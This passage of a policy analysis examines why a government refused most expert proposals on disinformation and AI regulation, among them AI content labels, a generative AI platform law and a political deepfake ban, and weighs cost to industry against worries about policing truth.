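| Compulsory AI labels | AI companies and platforms | Taskforce due to report in March 2027 |
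| Law on generative AI platforms | AI companies | Refused |
| Regulator or new powers for digital advertising | Advertising companies and platforms | "Under review" |
| Ban on political deepfakes | Anyone who publishes one | Refused |

A prime minister can reorganise departments or announce a centre without persuading any company to accept a new cost. The centre also let ministers show strength against Russia. A review of the monitoring unit would have been easy too, but it would have exposed the government to criticism.

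Ministers are also willing to regulate technology in some cases. A 2025 law makes it an offence to create fake intimate images of adults, and the government has proposed banning under-16s from social media. Neither harm depends on anyone believing something false. Ministers seem much more reluctant when a rule would require someone to decide what is misleading, partly because of the free-speech critics.

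Timing also mattered. The government gave the proposal for a national centre a lukewarm answer in the spring, then announced the centre in September, after the riots in Belfast, the Rycroft Review and a change of prime minister. The advice had hardly changed since 2020. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these events contributed, but advisers who had a detailed proposal ready, with French and Swedish examples to copy, were well placed when ministers wanted one.

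The government's decision on AI labels will help show why it refused earlier advice, because labelling would impose costs on companies without requiring anyone to judge what is true. If in March the taskforce recommends a legal duty to label and ministers reject it, cost to industry will look like the main obstacle. If they accept it, the worry about policing truth probably explains more of the earlier refusals.
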